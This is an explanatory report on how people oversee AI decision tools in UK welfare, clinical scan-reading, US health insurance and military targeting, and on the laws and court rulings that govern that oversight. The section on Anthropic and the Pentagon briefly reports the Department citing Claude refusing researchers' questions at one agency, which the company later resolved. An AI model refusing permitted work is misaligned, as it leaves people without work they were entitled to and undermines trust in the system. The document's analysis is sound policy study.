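# Human oversight of AI in welfare, healthcare and the military

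## What human oversight is and how AI enters decisions in the three sectors

Human oversight of AI means that an organisation deliberately assigns people to monitor an AI system and intervene to prevent or reduce harm. Welfare agencies, hospitals and armed forces depend on it because they now use AI to help decide which benefit payments an official examines, which part of a scan a radiologist looks at first, and which sites an analyst puts forward as military targets. The systems are often machine-learning models, which find patterns in past cases and use them to score new ones. A person usually still makes the formal decision. "Reviewer" is the general term for this person, who may be a caseworker, clinician, analyst or commander and who checks the system's output before or after it takes effect.

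### Monitoring, intervening and the layers of oversight

Researchers have used the term "human oversight" loosely. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it as a "deliberate human activity with the goal of sufficiently mitigating risks" when people use an AI system for a specific task. "Deliberate" means that someone has to hold the role, with training and a place in the organisation. A nurse who happens to notice an odd dose does something useful, but it doesn't count as oversight unless the hospital gave her that job. Gaube and colleagues judge effectiveness by whether harm becomes rarer or less severe, so having a person present isn't enough to make oversight effective.

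Monitoring means comparing the system's behaviour with a benchmark, such as a performance threshold, a legal standard or a professional norm. Evidence of a fault has to be available, and the reviewer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. Intervening can include correcting one output, halting the process, escalating a case or retraining the model. The person intervening needs authority and skill, and the intervention has to be practicable at that moment.

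Gaube and colleagues also separate the task from the oversight of the task, though one person may do both. A radiologist who reads a scan with an AI tool is doing the task; when she spots a wrong output and overrides it, she is overseeing. They then divide oversight into at least three layers:

- Real-time oversight acts on single outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient.
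- Systemic oversight looks across many cases, often over days or weeks, and changes the system or the way people use it. A developer who sees accuracy drifting and retrains the model is working here.
- Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. Their example is a hospital compliance officer who uses patient reports to demand retraining.

The layers matter because some faults don't show in a single case. A caseworker may find nothing odd in any one referral even though the model refers people of one nationality far too often.

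Standards for successful oversight also vary. The least demanding is handover, where a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection is more demanding because the reviewer has to find bad outputs among good ones. The most demanding is complementarity, which Gaube and colleagues call synergy. It requires the reviewer to change the wrong outputs and leave the right ones alone, and the person and the system to do better together than either would separately.

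### What the reviewer needs

Assigning someone to oversee an AI system doesn't make them able to do it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a reviewer is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

The first is epistemic access, which means sufficient, though not necessarily perfect, knowledge of what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or a workplace that ignores the reviewer's actions by default. Self-control means that the reviewer can choose a course of action and follow it through, which exhaustion can prevent, as can a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. Fitting intentions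 means wanting to reduce the risks while giving other interests their due. Ill will violates this condition, but an ordinary conflict of roles can too, as when a manager has to both hire the strongest candidates and police the hiring software for unfairness.

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible, so effectiveness equals moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. On this view, a reviewer without real power over the outcome is ineffective and, for the same reason, not responsible for it. The conditions come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues don't specify how much of each is enough in a given setting. Their scheme is therefore better at identifying ineffective oversight than at confirming that oversight is effective.

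Military researchers have arrived at a similar list. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a paper by Boardman and McNeish from the UK's defence science laboratory, sets out six dimensions that a NATO team developed: freedom of choice, ability to affect the system's behaviour, time to decide, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and ability to predict what it will do. This list includes time as a separate dimension, whereas Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure as something that erodes the other conditions. It leaves out intentions, perhaps because they are taken for granted in a chain of command. Boardman and McNeish use "nominal human control" to mean that a person is present mainly to satisfy policy and has little or no agency.

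### In the loop, on the loop and decision support

A human is in the loop when nothing takes effect until a person approves it. For example, a commander is in the loop if they have to approve each target before anyone fires.

A human on the loop watches a system that acts by itself, and can stop it. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) gives an example from clinical trials, where a system processes reports of non-serious side effects and staff step in on those it can't handle, such as when it is unclear whether a side effect is serious. Passing such cases to a person is called deferral.

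A decision-support system scores, ranks or recommends and leaves the formal decision to a person. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the benefit system, has a model that identifies child maintenance payments at risk of breaking down so that caseworkers can step in early. The department estimates that this keeps an additional 715 cases a month from falling into arrears, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers*.

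The labels overlap. A commander who approves targets from a ranked list is in the loop and is also using decision support. The labels also don't indicate how much the person contributes. If a reviewer accepts outputs mainly because a machine produced them, decision support becomes close to automation, which some scholars call "quasi-automation". Boardman and McNeish add that real-time supervision is sometimes impossible because an enemy jams communications, a defensive weapon has to react too fast, or one operator has too many systems to watch. People can then exercise control only beforehand, by limiting where, when and how the system operates. Review can also come afterwards. A legal overview in Langer, Dachselt and colleagues (2025), *Challenges of Human Oversight*, includes human examination of an output after the affected person has contested it, although the oversight duty in the EU's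 AI Act is narrower.

Kandikatla and Radeljić define human agency as the capacity to make informed decisions. For the reviewer, this means having real authority to depart from the output. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS) observes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that operators may avoid overriding a system for fear of the consequences if it later proves right. The person affected needs to know that a decision is under way and to be able to supply relevant facts and contest the result. Either person can have agency without the other. For example, a caseworker may be completely free to disagree with a model while the claimant has no idea that it picked out her request.

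### A benefit payment, a scan and a target

Universal Credit is the UK's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. New claimants who can't wait for the first payment can ask for an advance, and the DWP paid 1.4 million of these in 2024/25. The DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an official record of December 2025, describes how a model checks these requests for fraud. The model, which the DWP trained on the outcomes of past advances, uses data from the claim in real time to estimate the probability that a request is fraudulent. An employee reviews the available information for each high-risk request and approves or declines it. Computers approve other requests automatically, unless a separate fraud control catches them.

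The employee sees no risk score and isn't told that a model made the referral. The DWP also mixes in requests from a random control group, which makes it harder for employees to defer to the model and gives the department a comparison. Judged by the employees' decisions, the model is about three times as effective as random selection at finding fraud risk. High-risk requests that employees approve take a median of one day longer than automatic approvals. A claimant whose request fails can apply again, and the Universal Credit claim continues separately. Few requests are refused. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports around 7,000 rejected high-risk requests over three years and direct savings of under £5 million.

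The Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023) illustrated how review outcomes go back into the algorithm after the payment, so a caseworker's mistake can become part of its later training data.

The DWP uses a different check, the Targeted Case Review, for claims already in payment. The programme has examined over a million Universal Credit claims since 2022, according to the DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025). Its agents look for "incorrectness", which may or may not come from fraud, as Stevens explains in *DWP's Targeted Case Review*. The claimant may also be receiving too little. The department is now testing a model to help choose which claims to review, with staff still making the decisions, IBTimes UK reports in *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. In October 2026 the DWP told MPs that it uses no AI to refer claims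 directly for fraud investigation, according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). The two statements are consistent if a review does not count as an investigation, though the two may feel the same to a claimant.

Gaube and colleagues use the example of a suspected bleed in the head. The patient has a CT scan, and an AI tool highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. A radiologist or emergency clinician reviews the images and the tool's marks and, if they judge the output to be wrong, overrides it and changes the report. Treatment is based on that reading. A senior colleague audits diagnoses, and clinical safety officers watch for drift in the tool's performance. If errors cluster, a governance committee can restrict the tool to certain patient groups, or the clinical lead can suspend it and report to the vendor. Some hospitals could let the tool sort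 the queue with very little human involvement, in which case the first human judgement would come later than the patient might expect.

The military path can only be outlined because armed forces keep most details of targeting secret. Control starts before any target appears, when commanders set the area, the period and the permitted uses of the system, under rules of engagement and with legal advice. The system then sifts sensor and intelligence data and nominates a possible target. An analyst checks the nomination against other information and passes it on or drops it. A commander weighs military need, the risk to civilians and the legal advice, then approves or refuses the strike. If the commander approves, a unit strikes, and investigators may later review what happened. Every step after the nomination depends on what the system selected and what it left out.

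### How the three differ

| | Benefit payment | Head scan | Military target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears an error | A claimant, often short of money, and the public purse | The patient | The people at the site, bystanders included, and one's own forces if a threat goes unnoticed |
| Time available | Hours or days | Often minutes in an emergency | Seconds for some defensive weapons, far longer for a planned strike |
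| Reversibility | The office can pay later, though not undo the hardship | A clinician can correct the report, but not always the damage | None once someone is dead |
| Secrecy | The DWP withholds the model's design, data and scale of use | The patient's record is open to the clinical team; the tool's design may be a trade secret | Usually high, before and after |
| Chance of appeal | The ordinary appeal, with no separate route for the model | A second opinion or a complaint | None beforehand; perhaps an inquiry later |

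Review after a decision helps most in welfare, where an official can still correct much of the loss. In military targeting, the affected person can't correct the facts in time, so nearly all the protection has to come from the people and limits in place before the strike. Emergency medicine falls between the two, because the patient is present and can sometimes speak, but a missed bleed may leave no time to check again.

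### Errors, base rates and overrides

A false positive is a flag on a case that has nothing wrong with it, such as an honest claim, a healthy brain or a civilian vehicle. A false negative is a case the system should have flagged but didn't. Lowering the score at which a system raises a flag normally produces fewer misses and more false alarms, so somebody has to choose which error to tolerate.

The share of flags that are false depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that have the problem. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 benefit claims, 50 are incorrect, a base rate of 5%. A model that flags 80% of the incorrect claims and 10% of the correct ones would flag 40 incorrect claims and 95 correct ones, so only about 30% of its 135 flags would be right. If only 10 of the claims were incorrect, about 7% of the same model's flags would be right.

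The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that 20% of Targeted Case Reviews in 2024-25 found an incorrect claim, so four out of five found the claim correct. The 20% isn't the base rate of incorrect claims for Universal Credit as a whole, because the DWP aims the reviews at claims it considers risky.

Suppose a caseworker now checks the 135 flagged claims. An override is a decision that departs from the AI output, which here means clearing a flagged claim. The caseworker clears 76 of the 95 correct claims and, by mistake, 4 of the 40 incorrect ones. The correct override rate, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer changes, is 76 out of 95, or 80%. The wrong override rate, the share of right outputs that the reviewer changes, is 4 out of 40, or 10%. Either rate alone is misleading, because a caseworker who cleared every claim would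 have a correct override rate of 100% but would catch none of the incorrect claims.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it. It lowers the correct override rate because the reviewer stops looking for errors. Sterz and colleagues point out that the temptation is greater with a reliable system, since the reviewer's attention is better spent elsewhere most of the time. Excessive distrust raises the wrong override rate.

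Both percentages above cover only the flagged claims. The model also failed to flag 10 incorrect claims. With these included, the caseworker corrected 76 of the model's 105 errors, or about 72%. She could not have caught any of the 10 by checking the flagged files more closely, because nobody sent them to her.

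## What the law and military rules require of the human

Different rules cover AI used for benefit payments, head scans and military targets. EU law sets out a detailed duty of human oversight that covers welfare and medicine but excludes the armed forces. Data protection law limits what an organisation may decide without a person. American states regulate how health insurers refuse treatment, and the US military has its own directive on autonomous weapons. Nearly all of these rules require a person to be involved, but they differ widely in what that person must be able to do.

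### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems and divides them between the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it. A hospital that buys a scan-reading tool is a deployer, while a benefits agency that builds and uses its own fraud model is both provider and deployer.

Article 14 is mainly about design. Providers have to build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The purpose, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. The oversight measures have to match the system's risks, its autonomy and its setting. Providers can build them into the system or specify them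 for the deployer to carry out. The article then lists five things that the provider must enable the reviewer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions. In a benefits office, this would presumably include knowing which kinds of claimant a fraud model handles badly.
- Remain aware of automation bias, especially where the system gives information or recommendations to a human decision-maker.
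- Interpret the output correctly. A radiologist who sees "80%" beside a suspected bleed needs to know whether four in five such marks turn out to be bleeds.
- Decide not to use the system in a given situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Intervene in the system's operation, or halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

Much of Article 14 matches the conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues proposed. Reviewers have epistemic access if they can understand and interpret the system, and causal power if they can override or stop it. The duty on automation bias is weaker, because a caseworker can know that people over-trust machines and still accept every flag, and a provider could arguably comply by putting a warning in the manual. Article 14 also sets no minimum time per case and no rate of correct overrides that reviewers must reach.

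The Act also does not generally require a human in the loop. In many settings, a person who watches the system and can stop it could be enough to comply. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. There, a deployer may act on a match only after at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive the second check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

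Deployers have their own duty to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Authority matters because an override button is of little use to a caseworker whose manager reverses every override. The wording doesn't make clear whether "support" means a lighter caseload or just a helpdesk.

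### Which systems the Act covers

The AI Act covers welfare in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. Point 5(a), which Statewatch's *High-risk systems under the AI Act* reproduces, covers AI systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, including healthcare, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

A system can fall under this point without making the decision itself. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives the example of a tool that advises a case handler on whether someone should receive unemployment benefit. The page also classes as high-risk a system that flags applications for possible fraud, even though a case handler then takes over, because the flag can lead to scrutiny, delay or refusal. The UK is outside the EU, but the DWP's model for Universal Credit advances works in much the same way.

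A tool that only suggests which official should handle an application is out of scope because it doesn't evaluate eligibility. Software that summarises medical reports for a case handler is within point 5(a), but the Commission treats it as exempt because it performs a narrow task and the case handler must review the relevant information before deciding. This reasoning is somewhat circular, because the exemption depends on the case handler checking properly, yet it removes the system from the article meant to make proper checking possible. If a summary leaves out the one symptom that matters, a busy case handler may never look for it. The Commission's position could still change. It published its guidelines on high-risk systems as drafts in May 2026 and invited comments until 23 June, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026).

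Medical devices fall under a different rule, Article 6(1), which Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III* sets out. Under this rule, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, covered by the EU product laws in Annex I, and those laws require an independent body to assess the product before sale. The Medical Devices Regulation is one of these laws, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *High-risk AI systems*. Most software that informs a diagnosis needs such an assessment, so the tool that marks a suspected bleed would normally be high-risk. A system that only ranks patients in an emergency department, without assessing them clinically, can instead be high-risk under Annex III.

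Point 5(c) covers only part of private health insurance. AI that assesses risk or sets prices is high-risk, but the Commission says managing claims falls outside the point, even though the result may affect what care a policyholder gets. American states have focused on these claims decisions.

The Act doesn't apply to systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*), whether the user is an army or a private contractor. Future of Life Institute's *Recital 24* justifies the exclusion on the grounds that EU treaties leave national security to member states and that defence policy is subject to public international law. Because the use must be exclusive, a military image-recognition system could come back under the Act if a border agency used it for civilian work.

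None of the oversight duties apply yet, because the EU postponed them in July 2026 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus. According to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the rules for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III uses, such as benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to products such as medical devices. A system already in use before its date generally comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 for their older systems, so a benefits agency could use an existing fraud model for almost four more years before Article 14 applied to it.

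The Omnibus could also change the rules for scan-reading tools. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit certain requirements, including Article 14, for products already covered by a safety law that gives equal or better protection. Some of the oversight duty for medical devices might then come from device law instead of the Act. The limits must not lower the Act's overall level of protection.

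### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies, and it covers the decision rather than the design of the system. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a benefit clearly qualifies. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises the decision with suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision.

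Europe's data protection authorities said in guidance finalised in 2018 that human involvement has to be more than a token gesture, and that the person needs the authority and competence to change the result. An organisation therefore can't use the word "solely" to get around the rule by having an official sign each output and claiming that she made the decision. The guidance left open the harder case of an official who has that authority and almost never uses it.

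The EU Court of Justice addressed a version of this problem in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to pay what they owe and sells the scores to lenders. A bank refused an applicant a loan after receiving a SCHUFA score. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the agency described its method only in general terms. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

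The Court disagreed and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused consumer loans in almost all cases when the applicant's score was low. The judges also worried about a gap in protection, because the bank that made the formal decision couldn't explain the score, and the agency that could explain it wouldn't have to if its work was only preparatory.

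After SCHUFA, whether a person or a score made a decision depends mainly on how far the score determines the outcome, even if a person signed the decision. The ruling concerned a credit agency and a bank, so applying it inside a welfare office takes some interpretation. If officials refused nearly everyone with a high fraud score, the score would look very much like the decision. A score that only prompted a check would be different. Most of the DWP's Targeted Case Reviews find the claim correct, so if a model selected those claims for review, it would be hard to say that its score had decided the result.

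The Court did not set a percentage above which reliance counts as strong. A high rate of agreement also doesn't by itself show how well people are reviewing, because a careful official will agree with an accurate system most of the time. But Article 22 protects the person affected, who doesn't learn how a score was produced just because an official carefully reviewed it and agreed.

### Governments that allow more automation

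The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, then loosened this part of it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with new articles that let organisations make significant decisions automatically in many more circumstances. Organisations must still tell the person about the decision, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention if they ask for it. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

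The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can make regulations specifying when involvement counts as meaningful. Requiring meaningful involvement is a better test than requiring only that a person be present, but it becomes less protective if ministers set a low standard.

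In Britain, the Social Security Act 1998 already allows a computer to make benefit decisions as long as an official is responsible for its operation. The DWP automatically approves lower-risk requests for Universal Credit advances. The 2025 Act removes some of the data protection obstacles to automating refusals as well, although a disability claim would usually involve health data and so be subject to the tighter limits.

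New Zealand's government took a similar direction in 2026 with a social security bill to allow more automation in benefit decisions.

The case for this approach is strongest for approvals, because a claimant who is plainly entitled to money gains little from waiting for an official to agree. The approach is harder to justify for refusals. If an official reviews a refusal only when asked, the claimant has to notice the mistake, know that she can ask for a review and have the energy to do it. A rule that requires an official to review the case beforehand puts that burden on the agency.

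### What "sole basis" leaves open in American health insurance

American insurers require prior authorisation, meaning approval in advance, before they cover some treatments. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), by the health policy organisation KFF, cites a survey of 93 insurers in 16 states. Of those that responded, 84% used AI or machine learning for a broad range of tasks, including prior authorisation. The paper also reviews the laws that states had enacted by late April. Under many of these laws, AI must not be the sole decision-maker when an insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary.

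The wording varies by state. Illinois allows only a "clinical peer" to issue a denial based on medical necessity. Nebraska bars AI output from being the sole basis for denying, delaying or modifying care, while Arizona requires a health care provider to review the case independently before a denial, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). Iowa expressly permits AI to carry out the initial review, but a qualified reviewer must make the final decision, and a denial must come with a written explanation of the criteria, according to RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws*. Washington requires the reviewer to evaluate the patient's clinical history, the treating provider's recommendations and the patient's individual circumstances, PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* reports.

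A hypothetical insurer's software recommends refusing a spinal operation and drafts the reasons. A doctor glances at the diagnosis and signs. The AI was probably not the sole basis for the refusal if the glance counts as a second basis, even though the doctor added almost nothing. A regulator in Washington could ask whether she had actually considered the patient's history, while a regulator in a state with only the "sole basis" wording would have fewer grounds to object. SCHUFA's test would fit this case better because it is based on how strongly the outcome depends on the software's output.

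These laws also do little to regulate the steps before the doctor's review. Under a law like Iowa's, software can still select which requests need a closer look and rank them. Since the laws mainly govern denials, an insurer can also automate approvals. That is mostly good for patients, but the doctor then sees a selected set of cases, perhaps with a recommendation to deny already attached.

KFF identifies further gaps. Almost all the laws concern judgements of medical necessity, so they may not cover an administrative denial, such as a finding that the plan excludes a treatment. Most workers with insurance through their employer are in self-insured plans, where the employer bears the cost of claims. Federal law exempts those plans from most state insurance law and would probably override state AI rules too. It does require a "full and fair" review of every claim, but the federal government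 hasn't explained what this means when an insurer uses AI.

In a federal case, the Department of Labor alleged that a large claims administrator had denied claims automatically and in bulk, without assessing whether each treatment was medically necessary. The case, which may not have involved AI, ended in a settlement that set up a compensation fund. Mass denial without any review leaves obvious evidence for regulators enforcing an individual-review requirement. A doctor who signs a thousand recommendations individually, spending a few seconds on each, would be harder to catch unless regulators could see the time logs.

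Texas allows its insurance commissioner to inspect an automated system at any time, and California requires insurers to periodically assess their tools for accuracy and reliability. Inspecting the software won't necessarily show how the human reviewers behave, though.

Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run for older and disabled people, can't base a medical necessity decision on software that ignores individual circumstances, and a health professional has to review denials based on medical necessity. The federal government is testing AI-assisted prior authorisation in traditional Medicare in six states, through a pilot called WISeR. Medicaid, the federal programme for people on low incomes, requires "an individual" with appropriate expertise to make denials in managed care, but its rules don't mention AI.

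The state laws may not last in their current form. An executive order of December 2025 set up a federal task force to challenge state AI laws, and the Trump administration has since asked Congress to override those it considers "cumbersome". The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* argues that this will weaken enforcement and push states towards rules that insurers can evade more easily. KFF acknowledges that a national standard would be simpler for the public to understand, but adds that the government's deregulatory agenda could lead to lax oversight.

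### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main US military policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, issued it in 2012 and rewrote it in 2023. The 2023 version requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

"Appropriate" human judgement doesn't require a person to approve every shot. American diplomats have argued that the right level depends on the weapon, the setting and the task, and that judgement over the use of force is different from manual control of the weapon. A commander using a ship's missile defences, for example, exercises judgement beforehand by deciding when to switch the system on and what it may fire at. This makes sense for missile defence, but the directive sets no minimum, so "appropriate" could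 cover much less judgement elsewhere.

The directive also requires the military to test weapons under realistic conditions, train operators and give them an interface they can readily understand. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field. Some systems are exempt from that review, including supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden attack.

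Target-recommendation software largely falls outside these controls because of how the directive defines its terms. An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. It can still find possible targets, prioritize them and show them to the operator, and it doesn't normally need the senior review.

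A program that ranks buildings for an analyst may not count as a weapon, because it fires nothing. Even if it is part of a weapon system, the directive treats a person who approves a target as having selected it, however briefly they review the evidence. A system in which people approve hundreds of targets nominated by a machine could therefore receive less scrutiny under this policy than a rarely used weapon that selects its own targets. The law of war applies to both and requires commanders to take feasible precautions to protect civilians. But that duty concerns the attack and doesn't specify in detail how the software should work or what the reviewer must do.

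### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can try to add requirements by contract. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In later negotiations, Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that meet its conditions, so "all lawful purposes" could include a use that Anthropic wanted to rule out.

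After the talks failed, the Department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws in March 2026 and barred its products from defence contracts. Anthropic challenged both decisions, arguing that they were arbitrary, went beyond the Department's powers and violated the constitution, including the company's right to free speech.

The Department's case was about reliability, because it feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. It cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's claim that a potential operation would breach its terms of use. But Anthropic had resolved the refusals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), and the government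 dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version of Claude after deployment.

On 27 August, a federal court in California ruled for Anthropic on one of the laws, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system. The court found that the Department had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking publicly about AI policy, and it issued a permanent injunction. But on 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled two to one for the Department on the other law.

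The second law covers the risk that "any person" will interfere with a system, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority held that the law doesn't require hostile intent and considered it enough that Anthropic's training could constrain military operations. The dissenting judge thought the law did require malicious intent. The majority attributed the order to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and saw no link to the company's public advocacy.

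The D.C. Circuit's ruling leaves Anthropic's FASCSA designation in force, so the Department can continue to exclude Anthropic's products under it despite the California injunction, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. Anthropic had challenged the ruling by 13 November, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports.

The rulings suggest that, at least in the US, a contract is an unreliable way to require human judgement in the use of a weapon, though they don't determine how much judgement is needed. The Department has a serious argument that a private company shouldn't decide which lawful operations a military may conduct. But the existing rules leave the meaning of "appropriate" so open that a supplier with doubts about its own model has few ways to set a limit outside a contract. If Anthropic's position is that Claude isn't suitable for a particular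 task, the company is in some ways giving the kind of information about a system's limits that the EU's Article 14 expects from a provider.

### The UN talks of November 2026

An international treaty could set a common minimum, but states haven't agreed to negotiate one. Their main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 member states. Its review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026, gave government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

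Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. A month earlier, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

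The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. Her description is fair because the mandate at least moves the experts from discussion to drafting, but it places no new duty on any commander. Even a strong treaty might not cover target-recommendation software if it applied only to weapons that select and attack targets with little or no human intervention.

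The table sets out the main instruments, the ability each requires of the person and who checks compliance.

| Instrument | What the person must be able to do | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from December 2027 for benefits, August 2028 for medical devices) | Understand, monitor and interpret the system; override its output; intervene or stop it | For benefits systems, usually the provider's own assessment before use; for medical devices, an independent body; market surveillance authorities afterwards |
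| GDPR, Article 22 | Change the outcome, with real authority and competence, so that the decision isn't solely automated | Data protection authorities and courts, often after a complaint |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Take a meaningful part in the decision, or reconsider an automated one if the person affected asks | The UK data protection regulator and courts |
| US state insurance laws | Make or review a denial on medical grounds; in some states, evaluate the patient's individual circumstances | State insurance regulators, with powers to audit the AI in some states |
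| Medicare Advantage rules | Review denials based on medical necessity as a health professional | The federal agency that runs Medicare |
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023 text) | Exercise "appropriate" judgement over the use of force | The Department itself, with senior review for most autonomous weapons |
| UN instrument on autonomous weapons | Nothing yet; experts have two years to develop a text | Nobody yet |

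## Which cases reach a person, and what that person is shown

A reviewer can only check the cases that reach her, and she judges them on the information she has. Software now often selects those cases and assembles part of that information, so it can influence a decision before she acts.

### Choosing Universal Credit claims

The DWP confirmed its trial of a machine-learning model for choosing Targeted Case Reviews in November 2026. IBTimes UK reports that Dame Sarah Healey, the department's most senior official, said the DWP would consider alternatives if the model performed poorly. The department is keeping some of the model's criteria secret to stop people gaming the system.

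Existing reviews use simpler methods. According to the National Audit Office, the DWP picks claims using rules that flag behaviour or circumstances suggesting a higher risk of error, and adds some at random. In 2025 the DWP was also developing four machine-learning models besides the one for advances. Three were for detecting undeclared self-employed earnings, savings or partners. The fourth was meant to help staff detect and correct errors in Universal Credit claims, and may be the model now on trial.

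Being selected for review can affect a claimant even if her claim turns out to be correct. An agent asks her for evidence, and the DWP can suspend her payments if she doesn't provide it within two weeks. The agent then interviews her by telephone. An agent who suspects fraud refers the claim to the counter-fraud team.

A claim picked by a model could still end up under fraud investigation through that last step, despite the DWP's assurance to MPs about direct referrals. The MP who had asked about this also wanted referral and outcome rates by protected characteristic, such as age or disability, but the answer published by UK Parliament does not include them.

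The older model for Universal Credit advances shows how selection can burden some groups more than others. When it flags a request, the DWP pauses the payment until a caseworker responds. The department's fairness assessment for 2024-25 compared how often the model flagged each group with how often caseworkers confirmed fraud. It found that the model referred too many requests from people aged 45 and over and from non-UK nationals. Caseworkers approve the legitimate requests, but only after the claimants have found and sent more evidence, so even correct decisions don't remove the extra burden on these groups.

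The assessment could test only age out of the nine characteristics that British equality law protects. Too few of the claimants whom the model flagged had answered the department's optional equality questionnaire to test the others.

For *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (2026), Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson interviewed 22 claimants who had been through a Targeted Case Review. They conclude that the programme raises significant questions about fair process. They studied the existing reviews, so their work can't show whether a model would choose claims better or worse than the current rules.

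### The claims that nobody reviews

Suppose an agency has 100,000 claims, of which 5,000 are wrong. Its model flags 10,000 claims for review, of which 2,100 (21%) are wrong and 7,900 are correct. Nobody reviews the other 2,900 wrong claims.

Even reviewers who caught every error in the claims they saw would find only 42% of the wrong claims. Reviewers who caught 80% of those errors would find 1,680, about a third of the total. Better training could raise that share towards 42%, but to go further, the agency would have to select different claims or review more of them.

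The 21% in the example comes from reported DWP figures, and the other numbers are invented. By March 2025, Targeted Case Reviews had found 243,600 incorrect claims among 1,149,940, including claims where the department was paying too little. These are the existing reviews, so the figure doesn't measure the accuracy of the model now on trial.

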